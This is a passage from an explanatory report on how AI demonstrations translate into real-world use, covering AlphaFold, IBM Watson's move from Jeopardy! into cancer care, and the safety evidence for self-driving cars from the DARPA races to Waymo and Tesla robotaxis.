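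Mutations are also difficult for AlphaFold because it relies heavily on similar sequences from other species, and changing one amino acid leaves nearly all of that evidence the same. The predicted shape may barely change even when the mutation makes the real protein unstable. In September 2023, EMBL-EBI announced separate predictions of which genetic variants are harmful. These predictions used AlphaFold's structures.

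### What changed in the laboratory

The best-documented benefit is in X-ray crystallography. The X-ray pattern from a crystal lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the protein, and researchers often fill the gap by starting from a similar structure. If they have none, they may need further experiments. Pereira and colleagues tried AlphaFold 2's contest predictions as starting points for 32 sets of crystal data and solved 30, including 26 without trimming the prediction. The review *AlphaFold two years on* describes successes with proteins for which every starting point from earlier measurements had failed.

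These results show that AlphaFold speeds up one step and sometimes helps a stalled project move forward. They do not measure how many more structures or discoveries laboratories produce because of it, and the number of database users is weak evidence of that.

### Predicted structures and new medicines

Knowing a protein's structure helps early in drug discovery, but chemists also need a molecule that binds tightly to the right protein, reaches the right tissue and does little harm elsewhere. Clinical trials must then show that the molecule helps patients.

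Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. In February 2026 the company described a gap between predicting structures and discovering drugs, and presented a newer system meant to close it. The system also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which helps chemists decide what is worth making, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

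Jensen reports in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (2026) that Isomorphic Labs had raised $7.7 billion by November 2026, including the year's two largest investments in biotechnology. The company reported positive preclinical results for cancer and immune-system drugs but was still working towards its first clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The funding reflects investors' expectations and is not yet evidence that the drugs work.

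Some other companies' AI-designed drugs are further along. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, none had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. The closest, zasocitinib, was due for a decision in early 2027. Its discoverer, Nimbus, used both physics-based simulation and machine learning, so the drug's approval would be little evidence about AlphaFold. People also disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI discovery.

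The tracker also cites the FDA's typical success rates: about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of trials, 33% the second and 25–30% the third. At these rates, only 6–7% of drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. Structure prediction could improve the odds by helping chemists find better molecules, but it can't show whether blocking a given protein will cure the disease. Since drugs take so long to develop, the lack of an approved AlphaFold-based drug by late 2026 is only weak evidence that such drugs will fail.

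### Whether AlphaFold descends from AlphaGo

Hassabis describes protein folding as the first scientific problem DeepMind took on after AlphaGo showed that the company's technology was ready. This could mean that the victory gave DeepMind the people, money and confidence to attempt the problem, or that AlphaGo's techniques solved it, though there is little evidence for the second reading.

AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence and related sequences. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together as the protein evolves, so pairs that change together are probably close in space. The network repeatedly exchanges information between a table of the related sequences and a table of amino-acid pairs, then predicts a position for each amino acid. It learned mainly from measured structures, with no opponent and no tree of moves to search.

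One part of the training does slightly resemble self-play. DeepMind had a trained network predict about 350,000 unmeasured structures, kept the confident predictions and mixed them with measured structures to train a new network. But nothing checked these predictions against reality, whereas the rules of Go determine who won each practice game. Jumper and colleagues found that the network could reach high accuracy without this step, though the step improved accuracy considerably.

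AlphaFold's main ideas came from outside DeepMind. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that DeepMind built its 2018 entry directly on methods from the CASP community. The 2020 version added DeepMind's own new ideas and made heavy use of attention, a technique that had already succeeded in language processing. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) also credits the decades of laboratory work that produced the measured structures.

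The case that people and resources transferred is stronger. Hassabis and David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, both co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper. DeepMind had unusual expertise in neural networks and a larger team than a typical university group. The other CASP entrants together probably had more staff and computing power, but these were split among competing groups. The role of confidence is harder to assess, because nobody can know whether DeepMind would have passed over the problem if AlphaGo had lost.

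Other researchers might well have solved the problem a few years later. By mid-2021 Baker's group had reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 2's with its own network, although the group had DeepMind's outline of the method to work from.

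## The quiz show: IBM Watson after Jeopardy!

IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but few people needed a machine to answer quiz clues. AlphaFold's users, by contrast, needed the same thing that its contest had tested. IBM decided to sell Watson to hospitals, starting with cancer treatment.

In *Jeopardy!*, a host reads a clue and three contestants race to press a buzzer. The fastest answers, and a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so staying silent is often the better choice. IBM's researchers chose the show because they wanted a challenge as famous as Deep Blue's that was also relevant to the company's business. David Ferrucci led a core team of about 20.

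### How Watson answered a clue

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) illustrates part of the process with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Richard Nixon, whom President Gerald Ford pardoned.

Watson first parsed the clue's grammar and looked for a word indicating what kind of thing the answer was. Here the only such word is "he", which suggests a man. Other answers are countries, films or chess manoeuvres. The team found about 2,500 of these words in a sample of 20,000 clues. The 200 most common covered less than half the sample, so writing special rules for those 200 would have left most clues uncovered.

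Next, Watson searched its stored encyclopedias, news articles, books and databases for candidate answers, with no internet connection. This step produced several hundred candidates, and Watson could not get a clue right if the answer was not among them. The right answer was in the top 250 about 85% of the time. A quick filter then cut the list to roughly 100.

For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again for supporting passages, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence. One passage it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". One program counted the words shared with the clue and another looked for long matching sequences, and both gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A third compared who did what to whom and favoured Nixon, because the clue was about the person who was pardoned. Others checked dates and locations. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector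 in 1594, the date check ruled out Thoreau, born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined the scores into a probability that its best answer was right. It had learned from old clues with known answers how much weight to give each score. If the probability was above a threshold, Watson pressed the buzzer. Gianchandani (2011), in *Watson's Lead Developer*, a report on a talk by Ferrucci, writes that the threshold rose when Watson was ahead and fell when it was behind. All this took two hours per clue on a single processor, so IBM spread the work over more than 2,500 processor cores to answer within a few seconds.

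### The match and the right to stay silent

Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful champions, at IBM's research laboratory. Ferrucci (2013) dates the win to 14 January 2011, a month before the broadcast. Watson finished with $77,147, $53,147 more than the runner-up, according to the student newspaper Pipe Dream. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues that the host had to explain.

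A few games of *Jeopardy!* are weak evidence of question-answering ability, partly because large bets can decide the result. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledged this before the match. Their tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues were much more informative. In 2010, Watson could attempt 70% of the clues and get about 85% of those right. Human winners typically answered 40–50% of the clues in a game and got 85–95% of those right, while Jennings averaged 62% and 92%. The comparison slightly favours Watson, because it could attempt any clue in the tests, whereas the human players had to beat their opponents to the buzzer.

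The 85% also leaves out the clues that Watson would have skipped. Ferrucci and colleagues show how much this can matter with two imaginary systems that would each get 40% right if they answered every clue. A system that perfectly identified which of its answers were right could attempt half the clues and get 80% of those right, while one that couldn't identify them at all would get 40% right however many it attempted.

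Watson was between these extremes. It would have got roughly 70% of clues right if it had to answer every one, judging by a comparison elsewhere in the paper. Correct answers on the clues it chose to attempt made up about 60% of all clues (0.85 × 0.70). The other ten percentage points would have come from the clues it skipped, which means it would have got about one in three of those right.

Viewers saw one such answer in the final round, when every contestant must respond. The clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson said Toronto. Gianchandani reports that Watson gave Toronto a 14% probability, Chicago 11% and Omaha 10%, all below its threshold for answering. On an ordinary clue, Watson would not have answered, and nobody would have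 seen the mistake.

Watson considered a Canadian city because it did not treat the category as a strict rule. The team had tried strict rules, but they backfired. After Watson repeatedly failed to name a month in a category about months, Ferrucci had the team restrict its answers to January through December. Watson then missed a clue about Ramadan, the ninth month of the Muslim calendar.

Giving no answer when unsure is good in a medical tool, as long as a doctor takes over. But a hospital would need to know how many patients the tool could help with and whether doctors needed help with those patients, and the 85% figure didn't measure either.

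An earlier experiment better showed how well Watson would adapt to new work. In 2008, the team tried the system on questions from TREC, a research competition whose questions were worded more simply than *Jeopardy!* clues. It got about 35% right, compared with more than 50% on the quiz. After the researchers added components built for TREC and retrained the system on TREC questions, it got more than 60%. The methods could handle a new set of factual questions, but only after retraining on examples with known answers, which would be much harder to find for cancer treatment.

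### The MD Anderson project

The day after the victory, IBM announced in an advertisement that it was exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. According to Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, Ferrucci had warned colleagues that Watson was built to find word patterns and answer trivia, and might fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. Customers wanted their own Watson, but IBM had little to sell them.

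One of the first customers was the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas. It signed a contract with IBM in June 2012 to build the Oncology Expert Advisor, which would read patient records and medical literature and suggest treatments. The system was meant to share MD Anderson's expertise with cancer doctors elsewhere. The project started with one group of leukaemias, then added five more types and later lung cancer. CIO reported that the parties extended the contract 12 times.

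University auditors found that the project had cost $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). Almost $40 million went to IBM and most of the rest to the consulting firm PwC. IBM ended its support for the pilot system on 1 September 2016. MD Anderson had tested the system internally, but it was not in clinical use and no other hospital had tried it. The agreement with IBM prohibited using the system to treat patients, except for testing.

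Some of those tests went well. One leukaemia specialist called the tool's summaries of patient histories "amazing", and IBM said the tool had reached 90% accuracy in lung-cancer decisions, according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*. *Research and Application of Artificial Intelligence Based on Electronic Health Records*, a review of AI in cancer care, reports that the tool found 99.9% of the appropriate therapies for lung cancer and that 88% of its suggestions were appropriate. These figures suggest that the tool could often pick standard treatments, but they don't measure whether doctors would have treated patients better with it.

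### Training Watson for Oncology

IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and started selling it around 2014. Users entered a patient's details and received a list of treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended), along with relevant studies.

Despite its name, Watson for Oncology was a very different system from the quiz player, whose answers were determined by the passages it found. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American republished, reported that the oncology system's recommendations came entirely from training by Sloan Kettering doctors and that the studies were only background. The studies did not always match the recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon,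 said that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, although the supporting study was about patients whose cancer had spread there.

In 2018, STAT obtained slides that Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented the previous summer. Advisory Board's summary of the findings, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), reports that one or two doctors had trained the system on a small number of invented cases, so its advice reflected their preferences. (The 2017 investigation had reported a couple of dozen trainers, perhaps because it counted all types of cancer.) In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a prominent warning against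 its use in patients with serious bleeding.

Sloan Kettering responded that it believed the unsafe recommendations came from system tests and did not involve real patients. STAT reported no deaths from the product, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. Healthcare Dive reported that IBM said it had improved the software through 11 releases in the previous year, and that the product had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. These figures show wide use, but they don't measure how often the advice was good.

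Sloan Kettering also defended the invented cases. It had started with real patient records, but these showed how doctors treated cancer in the past, and standards of care were changing quickly. The argument is reasonable, but invented patients have no outcomes, so the system could not learn from them whether a treatment had worked.

### Agreement with local doctors

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured *concordance*, the share of cases in which its advice matched the decisions of local specialists. The Danish figure below comes from the STAT investigation, and the Shanghai figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*. The others come from *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, which summarises earlier studies.

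| Country | Cancers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark (one hospital, unpublished) | Not specified | About 33% |
| Thailand (new cases) | Nine types | 80% overall, from 63% (ovarian) to 95% (colon) |
| China | Breast and lung | 79% and 96.9% |
| China (Shanghai, 250 patients) | Colon and rectal | 91% overall, 72% for stage II rectal |
| India | Breast, lung and colon | 93%, 96.4% and 81% |

Researchers often defined agreement between Watson and doctors generously. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the doctors' choice was in either the green or the orange category. A treatment could therefore count as a match even if Watson had not ranked it first.

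Even perfect agreement would not show that patients benefited. Suppose Watson and the doctors agree in 90 out of 100 cases. Those 90 patients get the treatment they would have got anyway, so treatment can improve only in the other ten cases, and only if Watson is right and the doctors change their minds. A concordance study does not show who was right in those ten cases, and if it treats the doctors' choice as correct, it counts every possible improvement as an error.

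Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because these studies largely measured how closely medicine in each country resembled medicine at one hospital in New York. The Danish hospital dropped Watson, and one of its directors complained that the system relied too heavily on American studies. In one of the Chinese studies, the main reason for disagreement was cost. South Korean researchers found that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.

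Watson may have been most useful in hospitals without specialists. One hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's advice almost 100% of the time. Its patients may well have received better care than generalists could have given them unaided, but the agreement shows only that the doctors deferred to Watson.

A trial could have shown whether Watson helped patients by comparing survival and side effects between those whose doctors used it and those whose doctors did not. IBM had not run one by 2017, although dozens of hospitals were already using the product. Norden likened the demand for a trial to asking for a randomised trial of parachutes. The analogy is weak, because almost everyone who jumps without a parachute dies, whereas cancer patients without Watson were still treated by doctors. Watson's benefit, if any, would have been small enough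 that only a careful comparison could detect it.

### Quiz clues and cancer patients

Cancer treatment differed from the quiz in three ways that made Watson's job much harder.

A quiz clue has one right answer, which the show's writers know in advance. STAT's reporters watched three Sloan Kettering doctors and five IBM engineers prepare Watson to treat bladder cancer. The group had to decide what to recommend when the disease persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Another doctor pointed out that they did not have a randomised trial to support every decision, but the group still had to choose a colour for each treatment option.

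A Jeopardy! clue is a sentence or two of clean text that contains everything a contestant needs, while medical records are full of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, said that teaching a machine to read them was much harder than anyone had expected. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse avoided this problem by spending about 90 minutes a week entering patient data by hand.

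Watson's archive for the quiz could stay fixed, because facts about presidents and novels rarely change. But guidelines for treating metastatic lung cancer changed within a week of one conference presentation. Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at Sloan Kettering, said that doctors could not update the system that quickly because they had to add both new literature and new cases. Training it on seven types of cancer had taken nearly six years.

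### Poor management or unsuitable technology

Some people blame the failure at MD Anderson on how the hospital ran the project. The auditors examined only contracts and purchasing, and warned readers not to treat their report as a judgment of the technology. They found that the hospital paid contractors whether or not they finished the agreed work. Engadget (2017) reported that the fees were just low enough to avoid board approval. In 2016, the hospital switched to a new medical-records system that the tool could not read.

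Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* makes the most forceful case against the hospital's leaders. Chin had no background in AI or in managing IT projects, and the team apparently never checked whether other hospitals wanted the tool. Dinsmore also doubts that messy records caused the project to fail, because the team asked to expand it after working with those records for a long time. This is some evidence, but teams sometimes expand projects that are in technical trouble, especially when they are paid regardless of results.

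Bad management convincingly explains much of the cost and the lack of outside trials, but it explains Watson's overall record in cancer care less convincingly. Watson for Oncology had a different hospital partner and reached paying customers, yet it also struggled with records, updates and contested treatments. At the University of North Carolina, another partner, the former head of the cancer centre told Lohr that doctors and engineers "talked past each other for about a year". They eventually found that Watson was better suited to searching thousands of papers for treatments linked to a patient's gene mutations. It sometimes found options that the doctors had missed, but the resulting product did not sell well enough to survive.

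The projects did have the same IBM management, which chose the task. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had recommended starting with something narrower, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. This would have been closer to a quiz question, because the prediction can be checked against what happens to the patient. Kohn's bosses rejected the idea. The technology was poorly suited to recommending cancer treatments, and deciding to sell it for that purpose anyway was a management failure.

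### The sale and the surviving products

By 2018, more than a dozen partners and clients had ended or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to the medical marketing magazine MM+M. IBM discontinued its genomics product at the end of 2020 and also shelved Watson for Oncology. The health division had nearly $1 billion in revenue but made no profit. In 2022, IBM sold the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. Much of that business came from companies IBM had bought for their medical data and had little to do with the quiz show.

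Watson did better in ordinary office work. By 2021, the name covered a set of software tools for tasks such as accounting and customer service, and IBM said 40,000 customers were using them. One of the most popular was Watson Assistant, which answers routine customer questions. For Lohr's article, the Allen Institute for AI compared IBM's language tools with those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on standard tasks such as identifying people and places in text, and found that IBM's did as well or better. These products used the same broad kind of technology as the quiz player, though it is unclear how much of the original system they contained. About a decade after the match, large language models could discuss medical questions in fluent English, but they work very differently from Watson.

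## Self-driving: from the DARPA races to Waymo's robotaxis

IBM was selling Watson to cancer hospitals about three years after its Jeopardy! match. Self-driving cars took far longer to reach customers, although the market for them was obvious. Waymo opened the first driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, 15 years after Stanford won DARPA's desert race. Researchers had already been demonstrating cars that steered themselves for a decade before that race.

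### Two successes in the 1990s

In July 1995, two Carnegie Mellon University researchers rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the 2,850 miles. Its software, RALPH, used a camera to follow the lane, while the researchers worked the accelerator and brake. Two years later, a consortium of car makers, universities and public agencies demonstrated self-driving cars on a closed stretch of freeway in San Diego. Some travelled in close convoy, following magnets in the road surface.

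Urmson writes in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* that the 1997 technology worked reasonably well, but most research on road driving faded afterwards and funding moved to military projects. Car makers slowly turned parts of the technology into driver aids, such as lane keeping and cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead.

Driver aids were the natural product because a person can take over when the software can't handle a situation. On the trip to San Diego, people had to steer for about 50 miles. A driverless taxi would have had to drive those miles too, and they were probably the hardest.

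### The DARPA races

The US defence act for 2001 called for a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, judged in 2002 that the goal could not be met. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then organised three races for driverless vehicles.

| Race | Course | Finishers | What the course left out |
|---|---|---|---|
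| 2004 | 150 miles of desert | None (the best vehicle went about 7 miles) | Moving traffic, pedestrians |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | Five, led by Stanford | Moving traffic, pedestrians |
| 2007 | 60 miles of streets on a disused air base | Six, led by Carnegie Mellon | Pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights |

Going from 7 miles to a complete desert course in a year and a half was remarkable, but the task was much easier than driving to work. DARPA gave every team a rough map of the route. When Stanford's car, Stanley, overtook one of Carnegie Mellon's entries in 2005, the organisers had paused the other vehicle, so Stanley only had to drive around a stationary vehicle.

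The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, added moving vehicles and some traffic rules. Cars had to stay in their lanes, take their turn at intersections and avoid each other. They did not have to deal with children running into the road or cyclists weaving between lanes.

Three of the tools that teams used in these races became central to later self-driving cars:

- **Laser sensors.** Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Early versions scanned the scene in a single plane. In 2007 a company called Velodyne supplied a spinning sensor with 64 lasers, which took over a million measurements a second and gave the car a detailed three-dimensional picture of its surroundings.
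- **Detailed maps.** In 2005, several of the successful teams added aerial images and other public data to DARPA's rough map, so their cars knew something about the terrain ahead. In 2007, maps helped the cars predict where other vehicles would go and which way to look at an intersection.
- **Machine learning.** Lidar could judge only the ground fairly close to Stanley. The car used those measurements to train its camera system to recognise drivable ground farther away, which let it go faster. It also learned to slow down for bumpy terrain.

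Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, started Google's self-driving project in 2009, and Urmson, technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning 2007 team, later ran it. Google's cars combined lidar, cameras and radar with maps that eventually covered whole cities, and used machine learning to predict what other road users would do.

The races therefore succeeded in advancing self-driving methods, but none of the racing vehicles became a product. The military, which paid for the races, fell far short of its 2015 target, and a civilian company put the methods to use first.

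### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

In 2016 the research organisation RAND published *Driving to Safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They started from the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The calculation behind the 3/n rule works here too, with miles in place of runs. For 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no worse than the human rate, the distance it must drive without a death is

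n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles an hour for about 12.5 years without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If some deaths do occur, estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

The winner of the 2007 race drove 60 miles. By the same formula, 60 miles without a crash is consistent with a crash every 20 miles. Human drivers in the United States have about one reported crash per 500,000 miles. The race showed that a self-driving car could get through intersections with other traffic, which few people had seen before, but it provided almost no evidence about safety.

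Injuries are much easier to measure than deaths because they are more common. People report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human rate. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and a comparison with human drivers published in 2016 was inconclusive about whether they caused fewer injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they put cars on sale, so some of the evidence would have to come from the public's own journeys.

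### From Google's project to half a million rides a week

By 2014, Google's cars had driven more than 700,000 miles on public roads, with staff ready to take the wheel. Urmson expected self-driving vehicles to become commonplace "in the coming years". The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Police1 dates Waymo's robotaxi service in Phoenix to 2020, 11 years after the project began and 13 years after the Urban Challenge.

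Waymo took ten years to cover its first 10 million autonomous miles and about one more year to cover the next 10 million, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. It started taking passengers on freeways in California in November 2025. A year later it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

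These rides easily meet the definition of deployment, since passengers choose the trips and bear the consequences of any errors. But Waymo chooses the cities, and those in its published safety comparison get little snow.

The cars can also ask a remote worker for advice when they meet something confusing. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four per 100 rides or one every 200 miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that for this reason the cars are highly automated but not autonomous. One request every 200 miles takes far less human work than a driver in each car, but it is still a cost that a demonstration would not reveal.

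### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death. That works out at about 180 injury crashes instead of 1,020, and about three serious crashes instead of 58.

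Waymo takes the crash figures for its own cars from the reports that all self-driving car companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It takes the figures for human drivers from police records and adjusts them in two ways. It raises the injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and it gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense areas. The comparison excludes freeways.

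| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little between cities, while the human rate varies more than threefold. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on the human figures, which are less certain than Waymo's, but only a very large error in them would change the conclusion. If the human figure for San Francisco were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have 80% fewer injury crashes there. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would be about 74%.

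Another possible bias is that many of the cars are empty, so nobody inside can get hurt. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Waymo responds that crashes in which an airbag inflates fell by 82% too, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. This is a good answer, although it comes from the same company and relies on the same human data.

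Comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver also favors Waymo, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years. No comparable public figures exist for sober drivers or professional taxi drivers.

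Reimer objects that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a total going back years may not describe today's cars. This would worry a regulator more if recent figures were getting worse, but in California they were improving. Hubbard reports 6.0 collisions per million miles there in the third quarter of 2026, counting even the lightest contact, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

The evidence has also become much stronger as Waymo's cars have driven more miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles, or only about three crashes. With about 180 crashes, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference from human drivers.

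Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to compare their death rate with that of human drivers, as the company itself acknowledges. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were equally deadly, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of one death or none over that distance.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do is strong. Outside researchers can check most of it, since Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of crashes. Reimer thinks the public will demand much more than a modest improvement on human driving before accepting robotaxis everywhere. That is a prediction about what people will tolerate, and an 82% reduction is well beyond modest.

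### The freeway ban

*Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after 13 incidents in which cars drove into closed highway construction zones. Some of the cars had passed signs saying that the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May. It made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

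On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars, barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesman called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV said similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports.

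Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

The ban is consistent with the crash comparison, which leaves out freeways. Even if the comparison had included them, these incidents would not have counted, because the cars drove among road workers but happened not to hit anyone or anything. The DMV did not want to wait until a car hit someone before acting.

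The three cars near Burlingame also show a weakness in RAND's formula, which treats each mile as an independent trial. Robotaxis in a fleet run much the same software, so they are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, whereas when one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly. A million miles on ordinary streets therefore provides less reassurance about unusual situations than a million independent miles would.

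The closures are also a clear case of distribution shift. A construction zone changes the road from one night to the next, so a car's stored map may show an open lane where workers are standing. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes maps as one input among several, used to free the car's computer to focus on what is new, such as a sudden detour. The incidents suggest that this did not work reliably enough on freeways. The public statements do not make clear whether the cars relied too heavily on the map, misread the cones and signs, or made some other mistake.

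### Cruise and Tesla

Waymo's rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its robotaxi service because of a single rare accident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits that month, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what they could do. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California Assembly paper. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

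Pulling over after a minor collision is usually right. It was disastrous here because the car did not recognise that someone was underneath it, which almost any human driver would have noticed. The company's handling of the aftermath made matters worse. The end of Cruise is therefore evidence that rare situations can shut down a service and that a regulator's trust is hard to regain, but only weak evidence that Cruise's ordinary driving was bad.

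Tesla's best-known demonstration was an October 2016 video in which a car appeared to drive itself through ordinary streets while the person in the driver's seat did nothing. Tesla said the person was there only for legal reasons. In a 2022 lawsuit, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's driver-assistance software, testified that the company had planned the route in advance and made a 3D map of it, which customers' cars did not use. Drivers had taken over during practice runs, and one test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. The video left out all of this, so viewers could not tell how often the car failed or what it needed to succeed.

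Tesla eventually ran a driverless service in Austin. It began carrying passengers in June 2025 with safety staff aboard, and Tesla removed the staff from some cars in January 2026. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had planned for 500 cars by the end of 2025, but only about 20 were running without supervision in June 2026, according to 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, a report in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. The same report counts 17 known crashes between July 2025 and April 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. All 17 happened with a safety monitor in the car.

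The service then grew quickly. Tesla said at an event that its unsupervised mileage had risen from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September 2026 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That day Tesla also put its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car (NHTSA, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*). By early December, an independent tracker counted more than 1,300 vehicles in Tesla's robotaxi fleet.

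The Cybercab's safety is much harder to assess than Waymo's. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, explains that only four happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver. Without the Cybercab's mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate.

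The million unsupervised miles would not settle the question either. Even with no injury crashes, they would be consistent with a true rate of up to three per million miles, close to the human rate of 3.25 that Waymo uses for Austin. On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, which would be enough for a useful comparison of injuries, but Kothari notes that it was unclear whether the total included miles with supervisors aboard.

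### Whether supervised driving predicts driverless driving

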